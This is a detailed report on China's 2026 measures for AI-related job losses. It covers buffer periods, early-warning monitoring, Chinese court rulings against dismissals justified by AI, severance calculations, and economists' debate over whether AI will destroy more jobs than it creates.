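In September 2026, Jiangsu province said it would explore a minimum rate of human participation in labour-intensive industries, though it set no uniform rate. The effect would depend largely on how participation was measured. If inspectors counted staff, a company could comply by keeping employees who have no decisions to make. A quota for decisions made by people would be harder to fake, but inspectors would also find it much harder to check.

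### The unemployment buffer period

The State Council encourages companies to explore an "unemployment buffer period", a term that had never appeared in a national policy document before October, according to Economic Daily's *AI时代如何平衡创新和就业* (2026). Under such a system, a company tells workers in advance that it plans to use AI on a large scale in their area, then helps them move to other posts. The State Council does not set how long the period should last or what workers should be paid during it. Jiangsu's September measures also describe the buffer period as something to explore.

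The company has to act first because only it knows its plans, and the local employment service can't line up vacancies and courses until it hears about them. The guidelines set no penalty for companies that don't comply. Workers at those companies fall back on dismissal law, which in some cases requires 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay. The Guangdong translator negotiated a month to look for work while still employed. A one-month buffer would add little to what the law already gives some workers, unless it came with real help.

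Liang Zheng, who directs an AI governance centre at Tsinghua University, wants companies to train workers as they introduce AI, so that as many as possible can change posts without leaving the company. Some evidence suggests this would suit employers too. Zhang Junbin reports that in a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 89% of employees at companies that trained staff when they introduced AI thought it had raised productivity, against 69% at companies that did not. But the gap may exist because well-run companies train more, and the survey recorded employees' opinions rather than output. An employer that wants to close a whole department also has less to gain from training the people in it.

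### Monitoring and early warning

Government departments are to share data on AI and employment and build models that detect trouble in particular regions and industries. They are also to carry out a "special survey" on what the June plan's proposed survey system would track. This is firmer than June's instruction to research such a system, although the special survey could be done only once.

The State Council has placed AI-related job losses under the existing mechanism for preventing large-scale unemployment and told officials to prepare contingency plans. It sets no numerical threshold for raising an alarm or activating a plan. It also names no penalty for departments that don't share their data, so compliance depends on pressure from higher authorities.

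Layoffs are easier to detect than reduced hiring. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security, notes in Beijing News that companies may freeze recruitment or create fewer posts instead of laying people off. This leads to no layoff notices or unemployment benefit claims, but it hurts applicants, many of them young. According to Zhang Junbin, the economist Cai Fang sees no clear damage from AI in economy-wide figures but does see early signs in recruitment, such as fewer openings for new programmers. A useful warning system would therefore have to track vacancies closely, but the guidelines' monitoring clauses refer only to employment data in general.

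### A bank with a 1,000-person call centre

Zhu Yonghua (2026), in *无论AI怎么发展，就业都必须“友好”*, cites ShanghaiTech University research on hundreds of millions of job listings, which found that AI puts the most pressure on entry-level jobs in data entry and standardised communication that pay 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month. Suppose a bank employs 1,000 people to answer customers' calls, pays them 6,500 yuan a month each, or 78 million yuan a year in total, and wants AI to do the work. Suppose also that with the new software it would need only 350 people, 300 to take difficult calls and 50 to check and correct the AI.

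Technical feasibility and cost may still be the only standards for this bank's AI project, although Zhu Yonghua writes that technical feasibility is no longer the only standard for such projects. The compulsory job-risk assessment probably does not apply, because the bank already has its licence and is not entering a new market. The labour department could still ask for one "in light of actual conditions". If it did, and followed Tiantai's method, the bank would report that it expected to cut 650 posts, and officials would check the estimate and look for places for the staff. A state-owned bank would find the request harder to refuse.

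The order of adoption would not hinder the bank much either. Answering telephones is not dangerous, but the bank could argue that call centres struggle to keep staff. Officials might reply that the work is labour-intensive, but the State Council's wording refers to labour-intensive *industries*, and banking is not usually one. If the bank bought the service from a call-centre company, the same 1,000 people might well count as workers in a labour-intensive industry. The bank could then end the contract without dismissing anybody itself, and it is unclear which of the two companies should offer a buffer period.

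With no buffer, 650 people would lose their jobs as soon as the software worked. With a generous buffer, the bank would announce its plan, stop hiring and cut no one for two years. If 20% of the staff left each year, 800 would remain after the first year and 640 after the second, so 290 people would still need other work. The bank would pay about 72 million yuan more in wages over the two years than if it had cut the posts at once, which is most of the 101 million it could have saved. The guidelines offer no compensation for these extra wages.

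The generous version also eventually eliminates 650 posts. It spares most existing staff from dismissal, but future applicants bear more of the loss because the bank no longer replaces people who leave.

Some of the remaining 290 could retrain. Beijing News reports that a worker at the online retailer JD.com, who had spent nearly ten years in customer service and feared losing the job to a chatbot, became an AI trainer. Experience with customers helped the worker spot faulty answers and fix the material they were based on. JD.com says it has helped several thousand customer-service staff into upgraded roles over about two years, but this figure is hard to judge without knowing how many posts it closed. In the bank's case, the 50 checking posts could not absorb 290 people, so most would need openings in other departments or elsewhere.

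The bank could describe its remaining 350 employees as an example of human-machine collaboration. That description is fair if they can overrule the software and take as long as a difficult call needs, but not if they read out the software's answers to customers who refuse to talk to a machine.

Monitoring would detect 650 dismissals in one city fairly easily, for instance through social-insurance records, but two years of unfilled vacancies would be much harder to detect. Employees who lost their jobs could get careers advice, training and help finding vacancies if they met the local conditions, and unemployment benefit if they were insured. None of the measures would stop the bank from going ahead, though it would have to obey dismissal law with or without a buffer.

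### The planning agency's statement of 3 November

At a press conference eleven days after the guidelines came out, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised stronger monitoring and early warning of job losses from AI (National Business Daily, *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*, 2026). Wang also said the NDRC would adapt social security to changes in employment and ways of working, and provide a basic safety net open to all. New occupations such as data labeller and model trainer are to enter the national classification of occupations.

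Zhu Yanran's report of the same event, *密切关注人工智能对就业影响，发改委明确应对举措* (2026), adds that AI Plus projects will give priority to dangerous, dirty, tiring, repetitive or difficult work, such as mining, work at heights and emergency rescue. The NDRC will also draw up guidance that classifies uses of AI. This guidance could provide the list that the assessment clause lacks, although Wang did not connect the two.

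Wang also promised companies that regulators would set transition periods to give them time to adjust to new AI policies, and would support "sandboxes", controlled settings in which companies can test products with more room for mistakes. Workers, however, will get a buffer period to adjust to AI only if their employers choose to give them one. The government is speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law that could make the buffer period mandatory, but Wang did not mention the buffer period in the reported remarks.

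### Money, weak duties and local targets

Critics can fairly object that the State Council attached no budget to the guidelines. Chen reports that central government employment subsidies for 2026 come to 66.7 billion yuan. Divided among the roughly 26 million unemployed people in towns and cities, that would be about 2,600 yuan each, around half a month's pay at the bottom of the call-centre range. The subsidies must also pay for help to graduates and migrant workers who have had no contact with AI. Unemployment benefit comes from a separate insurance fund, so total support is larger.

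Officials' main answer is the safety net that Wang described. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) quotes Liu Enzhi of Tsinghua University, who says the safety net should give displaced workers a stable income during the transition. The Renmin professor in China Education Daily wants the government to explore income support for that period. Neither says how much this would cost, and their proposals suggest they consider the present system insufficient.

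The weak duties on companies have more defenders. Yang Zhiming, a former vice-minister of labour, says that nobody can stop machines from replacing people, but that empathy, coordination and responsibility remain hard to automate (Guo Jinhui, 2026, *AI抢饭碗还是造饭碗？*). On that view, a strict duty to keep workers would only delay their replacement. Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, told Beijing Daily (2026, *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击*) that there was no need to exaggerate people's anxiety, partly because the Chinese state can regulate the pace of AI and balance industrial upgrading with workers' rights. This is an odd argument for voluntary measures because, although the state may have that power, the guidelines give officials little to use against a private company that refuses to slow down.

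A better defence is that Chinese regulators sometimes start with soft guidance, as they did with algorithms. Trials of the buffer period could show what length and cost are workable before anyone writes them into law. This defence holds only if companies run the trials and officials collect the results.

Local officials also have AI targets. In December 2025, Chongqing's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) set a goal of over 70% adoption of AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and over 80% by 2027. The city's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) added a goal of more than 250 billion yuan for its core AI industry by 2030. A city can meet such targets, like the national ones, without replacing many workers, but the October guidelines set no comparable numerical target for avoiding displacement.

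The State Council has responded partly with a moral appeal, telling officials in its June 2026 plan to hold a "correct view of performance", a phrase the Party uses against chasing impressive figures for their own sake. In a question-and-answer session with Xinhua, officials also promised to hold local governments accountable for the plan and to monitor what they do. Some places have gone further. Hunan plans at least 500 reviews a year to check whether policies are consistent with employment goals, according to a People's Daily commentary, *将“就业友好”融入发展过程* (2026), which calls for employment to become a "hard constraint". That is roughly two reviews per working day, so many of them may be brief.

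Chen wants governments to include employment indicators when they evaluate overall performance. Fujian already does this for graduate employment, but that indicator would not change if a bank in the province dismissed 650 older call-centre staff.

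## Can an employer dismiss a worker because AI can do the job?

An employer usually cannot dismiss workers one at a time if AI is the only reason. A worker whose employer offers no buffer period has to rely on the Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008, which allows an employer to end a contract early only on listed grounds. Companies that replace people with AI have mostly cited Article 40, which permits dismissal after a "material change in objective circumstances".

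To use Article 40, a company must show that the circumstances behind the contract have changed so much that neither side can carry it out. It must also have consulted the worker about changing the contract and failed to reach agreement. It must then pay severance and give either 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay.

### The Beijing map-data case

Liu joined a Beijing technology company in 2009 and collected map data manually. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection using AI and closed Liu's department. It dismissed Liu under Article 40 at the end of that year. Liu won at arbitration, where labour disputes in China normally go before they reach a court. The company then lost in two courts, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Beijing's labour bureau publicised the case on 26 December 2025 as one of its ten model arbitration cases of the year.

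The company had to pay 791,815 yuan, Stephen G. writes. That matches double severance for 15.5 years' service at about 25,500 yuan a month.

The arbitrators used a definition that Beijing's high court and arbitration commission had issued in April 2024. It says the change must be one that neither side could have foreseen when they signed the contract, and it must make the main terms impossible to carry out or plainly unfair to enforce. The typical examples, according to Beijing Daily, are natural disasters and relocations or shutdowns caused by a change in law or policy. The arbitrators held that adopting AI was different because the company had chosen it to compete, and because any company should expect technology to change. By dismissing Liu, the company had passed an ordinary business risk on to an employee. It also had no proof that it had consulted Liu about other work, and that lack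 of proof alone would have been enough for it to lose the case.

The point about foresight is weak, since hardly anyone in 2009 could have predicted how AI would collect map data in 2024. The arbitrators are right only if foreseeing technical change in general is enough, but by that standard companies should also foresee changes in the law, which are a valid reason under the definition. The point about choice is stronger. The company decided when to switch and keeps the savings, so it is reasonable for it to bear the cost. Lu Jingbo, a legal expert for the national trade union federation, argues similarly in CGTN (2026) that the balance between companies and workers breaks down if companies take all the gains while workers lose their jobs.

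### The rulings of 2026

At the end of April 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court publicised a second case. Zhou, aged 35, supervised quality checks on a large language model's answers. In early 2025 the company decided that AI could do the checking. It offered Zhou a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed Zhou for refusing. *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (Pak, 2026) quotes the court's article on the case, in which the court found that the company was neither shrinking nor in difficulty and that the contract could still be carried out. The court also held that the offer was unreasonable because it meant a 40% pay cut.

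Zhou received more than 260,000 yuan. Deutsche Welle describes this as double severance. But Zhou joined only in 2022, so double severance at 25,000 yuan a month would have been at most 175,000 yuan. Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* also mentions compensation for "related losses", which may explain part of the gap.

Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) calls the ruling a significant precedent. It does not formally bind other judges, but Chinese courts publish "typical cases" to show how they want similar disputes decided. The president of the country's highest court prefers to convey policy through typical cases because formal interpretations take longer to write, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*. A Beijing lawyer expects the map-data case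 to guide arbitrators in the capital and perhaps elsewhere in northern China, Stephen G. reports.

Two later cases suggest that the rule is less absolute than Caixin's headline implies. In Guangzhou, a company abolished the job of Wei, a graphic designer, after introducing an AI drawing tool. China Youth Daily reports that arbitrators sided with the company, but two courts reversed their decision. Chen Shiyuan, the appeal judge, told Workers' Daily that there is no general answer to whether an employer can dismiss a worker because AI can do the job. In Chen's view, a court should ask whether AI's takeover of that job in that industry has become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. Wei's company failed this test because it still employed designers for whole projects, and it could not show that it had offered Wei training or discussed one of those posts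 with Wei.

The other case concerned Kang, who had been a cashier at a company in Yantai since 2015. The company said that a smarter financial system had made the post unnecessary. According to the Yantai news site Shuimu, the court found no proof that the technology required the company to close the post, and noted that the rest of the finance department was still working. The company had also judged Kang unfit for its vacancies before the consultation began, and its trade union had objected to the dismissal.

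If a translation agency's rivals all used AI and its customers would no longer pay for human work, adapting to that competition would still be the agency's own choice under the Beijing arbitrators' reasoning. Under Chen's test, the agency could argue that the change was irresistible, but it would also have to show that it could not retrain the translator for another post. None of the four employers faced this kind of market pressure.

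Lawyers also disagree about whether the law needs changing. Hong Guibin, a labour lawyer in Shanghai, told China Youth Daily that the rules have no gap and that the only question is how to apply them. Yin Feiyang, a doctoral researcher, argues in a paper the newspaper cites that the existing clause suits outside shocks but fits AI badly. Yin wants companies to have a separate duty to find positions for the workers they replace.

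### What a dismissal costs

Article 47 sets severance by a simple formula:

severance = average monthly wage over the past 12 months × years of service

A final part-year of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one counts as half a year. If a worker's wage is more than three times the local average, the employer calculates severance using three times the average and counts no more than 12 years. Under Article 87, an employer that dismisses a worker unlawfully must pay twice the severance.

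The table applies these rules to a worker who has eight years' service and earns 20,000 yuan a month. The cap has no effect where the local average wage is 10,000 yuan. Where the average is 6,000 yuan, the formula uses 18,000 yuan instead of 20,000, but pay in place of notice is still based on the full wage.

| How the job ends | Local average 10,000 yuan | Local average 6,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|
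| Lawful dismissal under Article 40, with notice | 160,000 | 144,000 |
| The same, with a month's pay instead of notice | 180,000 | 164,000 |
| Lawful collective layoff | 160,000 | 144,000 |
| Employer lets a fixed-term contract expire | 160,000 | 144,000 |
| Unlawful dismissal | 320,000 | 288,000 |

Companies that lose in court have often already paid severance, so they owe only the difference between that and the compensation due. Wei's employer had paid about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 in place of notice, and the courts ordered it to pay another 35,000, roughly four months of Wei's wages.

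### Collective layoffs

A company that wants to dismiss at least 20 people, or at least 10% of its staff, can use Article 41, which lists "major technological innovation" as a ground. It must first try changing people's contracts, and can dismiss them only if it still needs to cut jobs. It must explain the situation to the union or the whole staff 30 days ahead, listen to their views and report its plan to the labour department. It does not need the department's approval. It must give priority to keeping sole earners with dependants and people on long or open-ended contracts. It cannot dismiss some groups this way, such as pregnant women.

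AI can thus be a lawful reason to dismiss 25 people but not to dismiss one. Chen's reading of the law depends on this division, because the guidance Chen cites excludes the grounds for collective layoffs from "objective circumstances". The difference is defensible, since a large layoff at least brings in the union and the labour department. But the result is strange for medium-sized cuts. A company with 1,000 employees that wants to cut 15 posts is below both thresholds, so it must either reach agreements with the 15 or risk paying double.

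The Workers' Daily article *'AI Employees' Are More Useful* describes a 32-year-old data developer surnamed Jiang, whose employer in the finance industry plans to dismiss half of Jiang's department because AI has learned most of the work. The plan could be lawful if it dismisses at least 20 people, but the company would still have to persuade a court that its AI tool was a *major* innovation. None of the four published cases tested that point.

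### Expiring contracts and agency workers

Stephen G. lists attrition, short contracts and labour dispatch (hiring through an agency) as ways companies get around the dismissal rules. Attrition, as in the call-centre example, involves no dismissal.

A company does not need a reason to let a fixed-term contract expire. It owes ordinary severance unless the worker has turned down a renewal on the same or better terms. The main limit is that workers can generally demand an open-ended contract after two consecutive fixed-term contracts or ten years with the same employer. Courts in Shanghai have traditionally let employers decline to renew when the second contract ends, while courts in most other places have not. Either way, a graduate on a first contract has little protection when it expires.

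An agency worker's legal employer is the agency. The company where they work can send them back when its agreement with the agency ends, even if it didn't renew the agreement because of AI. The agency must offer contracts of at least two years and pay at least the local minimum wage between placements. Someone earning 20,000 yuan a month could therefore drop to the minimum wage without being dismissed. National rules restrict agency staff to 10% of a company's workforce and to temporary, auxiliary or substitute posts, but a company can avoid these limits by outsourcing the whole task.

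### Couriers with no contract

A courier without a written contract can still be an employee. Courts look at how the work is organised in practice, including who sets the hours, pay and penalties. If they find an employment relationship, the courier has the same protection against dismissal as Liu or Zhou.

Without an employment relationship, a worker has no dismissal to challenge. A platform that buys delivery drones can send fewer orders to couriers who are not its employees, without owing them severance. Gong Piming, a researcher at a state think tank, writes in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* that the standards for recognising employment have become unclear on platforms, leaving gaps in social security and workplace safety. The four rulings do not protect people in this position, who make up a large part of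 China's flexible workforce.

### Reassignment at lower pay

An employer can try to avoid paying compensation by offering a worker a worse job and hoping they resign. The Yantai judges warned companies against using transfers to push people out, and against large pay cuts or heavier workloads. CGTN reports that the Hangzhou court encouraged employers to train people for more skilled posts before considering sideways moves, and to pay extra commuting or relocation costs.

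No court has said how large a pay cut would be reasonable. Suppose Zhou's company had offered its only vacancy at the normal rate for that work, 20% below the old salary. Zhou could have refused, because changing a contract requires both sides' agreement. A fair offer would have helped the company prove that it had consulted Zhou properly. But under the Beijing arbitrators' reasoning, the dismissal would still have been unlawful, because adopting AI is not an "objective" change, however well the company behaves. Strictly applied, this reasoning gives employers less reason to make good offers. The Guangzhou approach creates better incentives because it counts serious attempts at retraining in the employer's favour.

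### Do the rulings protect jobs or set a price?

The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*, reports that the courts held employers responsible for keeping such workers on the payroll. But all four workers asked for money and got it. Under Article 48, a worker can ask for the job back instead, but the court awards compensation if the contract can no longer be carried out. An employer that has closed the department can argue fairly convincingly that this is the case.

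So a company can usually dismiss the worker if it is willing to pay, and the cost is not very high. For the worker in the table, an unlawful dismissal costs 160,000 yuan more than ordinary severance. The company would save that much in wages in eight months, leaving aside the cost of the AI. The bank that wants to replace 650 call-centre workers on 6,500 yuan a month would owe them about 42 million yuan in double compensation if they had an average of five years' service. That is less than the 51 million yuan it would save on wages in one year.

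Many workers also never file a claim. Stephen G. points to the tedious procedure and the fear that an arbitration record will put off future employers. Zhou's dispute lasted more than a year. The law doubles the severance owed to a worker who claims and wins, so if fewer than half of dismissed workers would do so, a company would spend less by paying nobody at first than by paying everyone the lawful severance. Online commentators who think employers risk only the severance they already owed are wrong about the law, but they may be about right on the average cost.

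The rulings still improve workers' position. Without them, a company could offer the eight-year worker 180,000 yuan and call that the legal maximum. Now the worker can ask for closer to 320,000, and the company has a reason to consider retraining if that costs less. Jiang Xiaotong, Zhou's lawyer, says people have become far more willing to take legal action. According to Sixth Tone, Hangzhou handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025, up 62% from the year before, though only some involved AI.

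But this protection is weaker for newer workers, because the cost of dismissing someone rises with length of service. Unlawfully dismissing someone after one year on 20,000 yuan a month costs 40,000 yuan. A company that wants to save money will therefore start with its newest staff, who are often young, and keep its older employees.

A court can also act only after a dismissal. Ma Yide, a member of the national legislature, wants companies to submit an employment impact report and undergo an evaluation before replacing workers with AI on a large scale, according to *Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal* (Wang, 2026). Regulators would then learn of the plan before workers lost their jobs, and the requirement would also cover private companies.

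## Will AI destroy more jobs than it creates? Chinese economists and the evidence

China's economy-wide figures do not yet show that AI has reduced employment, although companies already seem to be hiring fewer people for some kinds of work. Cai Fang, a labour economist and former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks AI will destroy jobs faster than it creates them unless the state intervenes. Many officials and some academics instead expect new jobs to replace the lost ones after a difficult transition. Severance pay and retraining could get most displaced workers through such a transition, but if Cai is right, many of them will have no comparable job to move to.

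### Why Cai thinks this wave is different

People have feared "technological unemployment" on and off since the Industrial Revolution, but Cai thinks AI could replace workers in almost every occupation (*How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, July 2024). Once artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at nearly any mental task) arrives, Cai expects no job to be safe, whether simple or complex, physical or intellectual.

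Cai also points to the speed of AI's progress. Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence came 180 years after a fake chess-playing machine of 1770. A computer beat the world chess champion 47 years after the paper, and one beat the best Go players about 20 years after that. The video generator Sora followed ChatGPT by only about a year. This timeline is weak evidence because the first item was a hoax and the others measure different things, but AI's continued rapid improvement since 2024 supports the point about speed.

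Cai writes that governments and companies treat leadership in AI as a matter of survival, and compares their rivalry to the arms and space races of the Cold War. Large models are also expensive to build and run. To recover the money, developers have to sell products that raise their customers' productivity, and customers raise productivity by using less labour. Cai concludes that large-scale job losses are almost inevitable.

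Cai's argument works only if productivity grows faster than demand, which is likely in some industries and not in others. The number of workers a company needs is its output divided by output per worker. If AI lets each translator at an agency do three times as much, the agency needs only a third of its translators if orders stay the same, but all of them if cheaper translation triples the orders.

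Cai's last premise holds even where demand keeps up. Cai agrees with optimists that technology has historically mostly moved people into more skilled jobs. But the people who get the new jobs are usually not those who lost the old ones, and often not even of the same generation. Cai expects the time between losing an old job and getting a new one to grow.

### Where a displaced worker could go

Cai lists five kinds of job that displaced workers might move to and names most of them after economists.

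| Cai's name for it | Where the worker goes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mnuchin-style | A post that needs higher skills | It does not appear by itself, and someone else usually gets it |
| Reverse Kuznets | An industry with lower productivity and pay | The job is less secure and less respected than the old one |
| Baumol cost disease | A service in strong demand whose productivity is hard to raise, such as the performing arts | The number of these posts has a limit |
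| Say's law | Work that serves new kinds of consumption | Nobody can say in advance what it will be |
| Keynesian | An activity that society decides to count as work, or a life without paid work | Someone has to pay for it through transfers |

The first name is a joke at the expense of Steven Mnuchin, a former US treasury secretary who was still optimistic about AI and jobs. Simon Kuznets thought that workers normally move to more productive industries as a country develops, and the second kind of job reverses this. A bookkeeper who becomes a courier has moved to a less productive industry, but official figures would still count them as employed.

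The Keynesian group is the oddest. Cai gives the example of someone who considers themselves a writer but has published nothing. Under the survey definition, this person is not employed because they did less than an hour of paid work in the past week. A rich enough society could decide to count them as employed and pay them. This is a proposal about income, and calling it employment changes very little, except that it may spare people the stigma of being out of work.

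In 2025, Cai argued for turning reverse-Kuznets moves into Baumol ones, so that workers who move into less productive jobs don't lose pay. Suppose a call-centre worker earning 6,500 yuan a month becomes a carer for the elderly. Care work is hard to make more productive, so the market might pay only 4,000 yuan. If society uses some of AI's gains in other sectors to pay 6,500, the worker avoids the pay cut. Cai describes this as separating pay from productivity, within the limits of what society needs and can afford.

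### The case for steering AI towards employment

In 2024 Cai mostly discussed how to adapt to job losses. The 2025 article asks whether developers and companies could aim for something other than replacing people. It draws on the US-based economist Daron Acemoglu, who treats AI as a platform that can either automate existing work or create new, more productive tasks for people.

Economists usually argue that companies invent and buy labour-saving machines because workers have become scarce and expensive. Cai accepts that this explains China's adoption of robots. China's population aged 15 to 64 peaked in 2013, and its average real wages rose 128% between 2006 and 2021, compared with 57% worldwide. In 2023 Chinese companies installed 276,000 industrial robots, 51% of the world total. They then had about 1.76 million in operation, a number that had grown 17% a year since 2018.

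Cai thinks AI could break the link between a scarcity of workers and the direction of technology. AI is becoming so cheap and capable that companies may keep replacing workers out of habit, even where workers are plentiful. China's young graduates would be a good example. But if scarcity no longer determines the direction of technology, people can choose a different one, so Cai calls AI's effect on jobs increasingly a matter of choice.

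The claim that such a choice exists has two parts. First, a factory where 100 workers make 100 units can raise productivity by 25% either by making the same 100 units with 80 workers or by making 125 units with all 100. Cai lists ways to do the latter, such as better products, smoother supply chains and new business models. Second, productivity is not the only aim worth pursuing. AI can also help with child development, health care, elderly care and environmental protection, and Cai thinks these aims are compatible with creating jobs.

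The factory still has to sell the extra 25 units. Cai recognises this and sets out three steps that must all happen: AI raises productivity, higher productivity raises household incomes, and higher incomes create new demand. If wages lag behind output, the second step fails.

Cai argues that the state should favour workers whose jobs are at risk, rather than stay neutral between workers and companies, because workers start out as the weaker side. To support this, Cai uses a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of society without knowing what position they will hold in it. They would protect the worst-off because they might end up among them. Cai wants humans to make or closely check decisions on hiring and mass dismissal, and wants governments and companies to have a duty to retrain workers.

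The most original proposal is to reduce employers' incentive to automate by having the state provide more of what workers' families need. Families could then live on lower wages, so employers would save less by replacing workers. For instance, a worker who earns 6,000 yuan a month and spends 1,500 of it on school and medical costs could accept 4,500 if those services were free. In support, Cai compares 118 countries and regions and finds that as income per person rises, government spending takes up a larger share of the economy and household consumption a smaller one.

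The comparison does not show that Cai's proposal would work, because it concerns how countries divide their spending, while the proposal depends on what employers pay for labour. Rich countries with generous public services have some of the highest labour costs in the world. The government would also have to fund the services, and if it did so through payroll contributions, employers would still be paying for them. The proposal could work if the taxes fell mainly on profits or land, but the case for it would then depend more on the tax system than on the public services.

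### Can the state change what companies want?

Cai concedes that companies cut labour costs to survive and that nobody can abolish this motive. Zhu Xufeng, dean of Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management, goes further. In remarks quoted by index.vn, he says that technology is meant to raise efficiency and reduce the demand for labour, so replacing workers is a recurring part of human progress. If he is right, developers asked for AI that does not replace workers would have to make worse AI.

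Cai's own account of international competition raises a similar problem, because a government that believes its survival depends on AI will hesitate to discourage the uses that fund it. Steering may also fail because the same model can replace workers or help them do more. A developer who sells a language model to a law firm does not know whether the firm will use it to take on more clients or to dismiss junior staff, and officials have even less information than the developer.

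These objections apply more to steering what kinds of AI are invented than to steering how AI is used. The state can decide, for example, whether public hospitals use AI to see more patients or to employ fewer nurses. It has much less influence over how AI is used in private offices, where AI agents are most useful.

Chinese writers seldom frame the debate this way. Geopolitechs sorts them into four camps by how severe they expect the effects to be and what worries them most. None of the camps is defined by doubt that the state can steer technology. The trade-union newspaper *Workers' Daily* supported intervention in a June 2026 editorial. It called for caution towards AI adopted only to reduce human labour and said such decisions "should not be left entirely to market forces", according to Bloomberg's *AI wave sparks alarm in China with call to protect worker rights*.

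### The case for net job creation

Qiu Chaoyi (2026) argues in the commentary *人工智能越来越强，咱们的“饭碗”还端得稳吗？* that the steam engine, the assembly line and the industrial robot each destroyed jobs and made people fear mass unemployment, but that new investment and consumption then created many more jobs. Qiu expects AI to squeeze standardised, entry-level work but thinks this will push workers towards better jobs, and points to more than 70 new occupations that China recognised in five years.

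The historical argument is partly persuasive, because predictions of permanent mass unemployment have repeatedly been wrong. But it does not refute Cai's claim that AI differs from earlier machines in the range of work it can do. Displaced farm workers could move to factories, and displaced factory workers to offices, because machines could not yet do that work.

The new occupations are poor evidence for either side because their official listing doesn't show how many people work in them. In October 2026 the labour ministry counted 72 from the past five years and another 11 since the start of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). An entry in the official classification means that the work exists, and it may help people doing that work get certificates or training subsidies.

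Geopolitechs summarises a more careful case made by experts linked to the labour ministry. They think growth in AI-related jobs in research, maintenance and training could match or exceed the losses, and that the main problem is timing. In their view, AI may shorten the usual delay between losses and new jobs by helping new industries develop faster. Cai makes the same point about start-ups in the 2025 article. Both sides accept that losses tend to come first, and they disagree mainly about whether the gap will close without a large change in policy.

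Specialist AI jobs could not make up for large job losses. The think-tank researcher Gong Piming cites a labour-ministry estimate that China is short of more than 5 million AI professionals. Filling all those posts would employ about 0.7% of the country's workers. The optimists' case therefore depends on jobs outside the AI industry, which appear when people have more money to spend.

An older forecast shows that dependence. *The net impact of AI and related technologies on jobs in China*, by the consultancy PwC, estimated that AI, robots and autonomous vehicles would displace about 26% of existing jobs between 2017 and 2037 but increase employment by 12% overall, or roughly 90 million jobs. That net gain would require new jobs equal to 38% of the original total, which PwC expected to come from higher productivity, incomes and spending. The forecast predates today's AI agents. China's shrinking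 population also makes 90 million extra workers hard to imagine, so the estimate is best read as a forecast of demand for labour.

Zhu Xufeng expects "short-term pain", after which displaced workers will move into new industries. Economists quoted in Xinhua's *China Seeks to Cushion AI Impact on Jobs, Build Talent Strength* (2026) likewise see AI as transforming jobs more than eliminating them. Zhu Yanran reports that Wei Qijia of the State Information Center wants people to separate the long-term trend from the pain of transition, without exaggerating the shock or avoiding the problem.

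Cai has also become less categorical. In 2024, Cai described job losses as "almost inevitable". At a 2026 conference in Shanghai, the economist called the size of the coming shock highly uncertain and described the present as a brief quiet period in which to prepare. Cai proposed wider access to AI and early support for industries such as services, where demand can grow a lot but productivity is still low. Cai still does not expect technology to correct itself.

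### Robots, job advertisements and a model that learns

The longest record comes from China's experience with industrial robots. In *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (2022), Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang followed Chinese households over several years and compared people in places more and less exposed to robots. Employment and hourly earnings fell where exposure was greater, mostly for less educated workers, while those who kept their jobs worked longer hours. This shows that displaced workers did not all find equally good work nearby. The study can't establish the national effect on jobs, because a comparison between places can miss jobs that robots create elsewhere, for example at a supplier in another province.

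Researchers studying how language models affect employment in China mostly rely on job advertisements. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, and co-authors estimated how much of each occupation's work a model could do and compared this with vacancies on the recruitment site Zhaopin. Demand weakened more in occupations where models could do more of the work. Vacancies show reduced hiring before it appears in unemployment figures. The main difficulty is separating the effect of AI from that of China's property slump and the troubles of its internet companies, which also reduced demand for office workers over the same period.

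ShanghaiTech University's July 2026 report adds a second measure. According to Yicai's *China's Labor Market in AI Era* (2026), the researchers sort work by exposure to AI and by how far people and AI complement each other. Both a surgeon and a data-entry clerk may use AI for many tasks, but a hospital still needs the surgeon. The university's press release, carried in Yicai's *AI Restructures China's Labor Market But ‘Job Disappearance’ Is False Proposition* (2026), goes further than this method can support, because an occupation can survive while employing far fewer people. The researchers themselves found the most pressure on entry-level data entry and standardised communication.

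PwC's *AI时代劳动力市场的双轨发展趋势* (2026) has more encouraging findings about companies that use AI heavily. It draws on more than a billion job advertisements from six continents, including mainland China's. The companies with the largest productivity gains also raised pay and took on staff. That may be because AI made them more productive, or because companies that were already growing could afford both AI and new staff. The findings are worse for beginners, since employers' demand for abilities such as leadership and strategic thinking is seven times as high in the entry-level jobs most exposed to AI as in those least exposed.

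In the small industry that makes short dramas for mobile phones, the number of live-action series fell by about 75% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, as producers increasingly used generative AI, according to Chinese media reports cited by Fortune (2026). A live-action series needs actors, a camera crew and make-up artists, and an AI-generated one may need none of them. But the share of jobs lost is probably smaller than 75%, because some of these people could find work on other productions and the new series need people to write prompts and edit.

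Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li (2026), in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, extend a theoretical model by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that treats the economy as a collection of tasks. In the original model, automation moves tasks from people to machines, but employment can hold up if new tasks also emerge in which people have the advantage. Bai and colleagues add the assumption that AI can learn by itself, which worsens the predicted effect on jobs.

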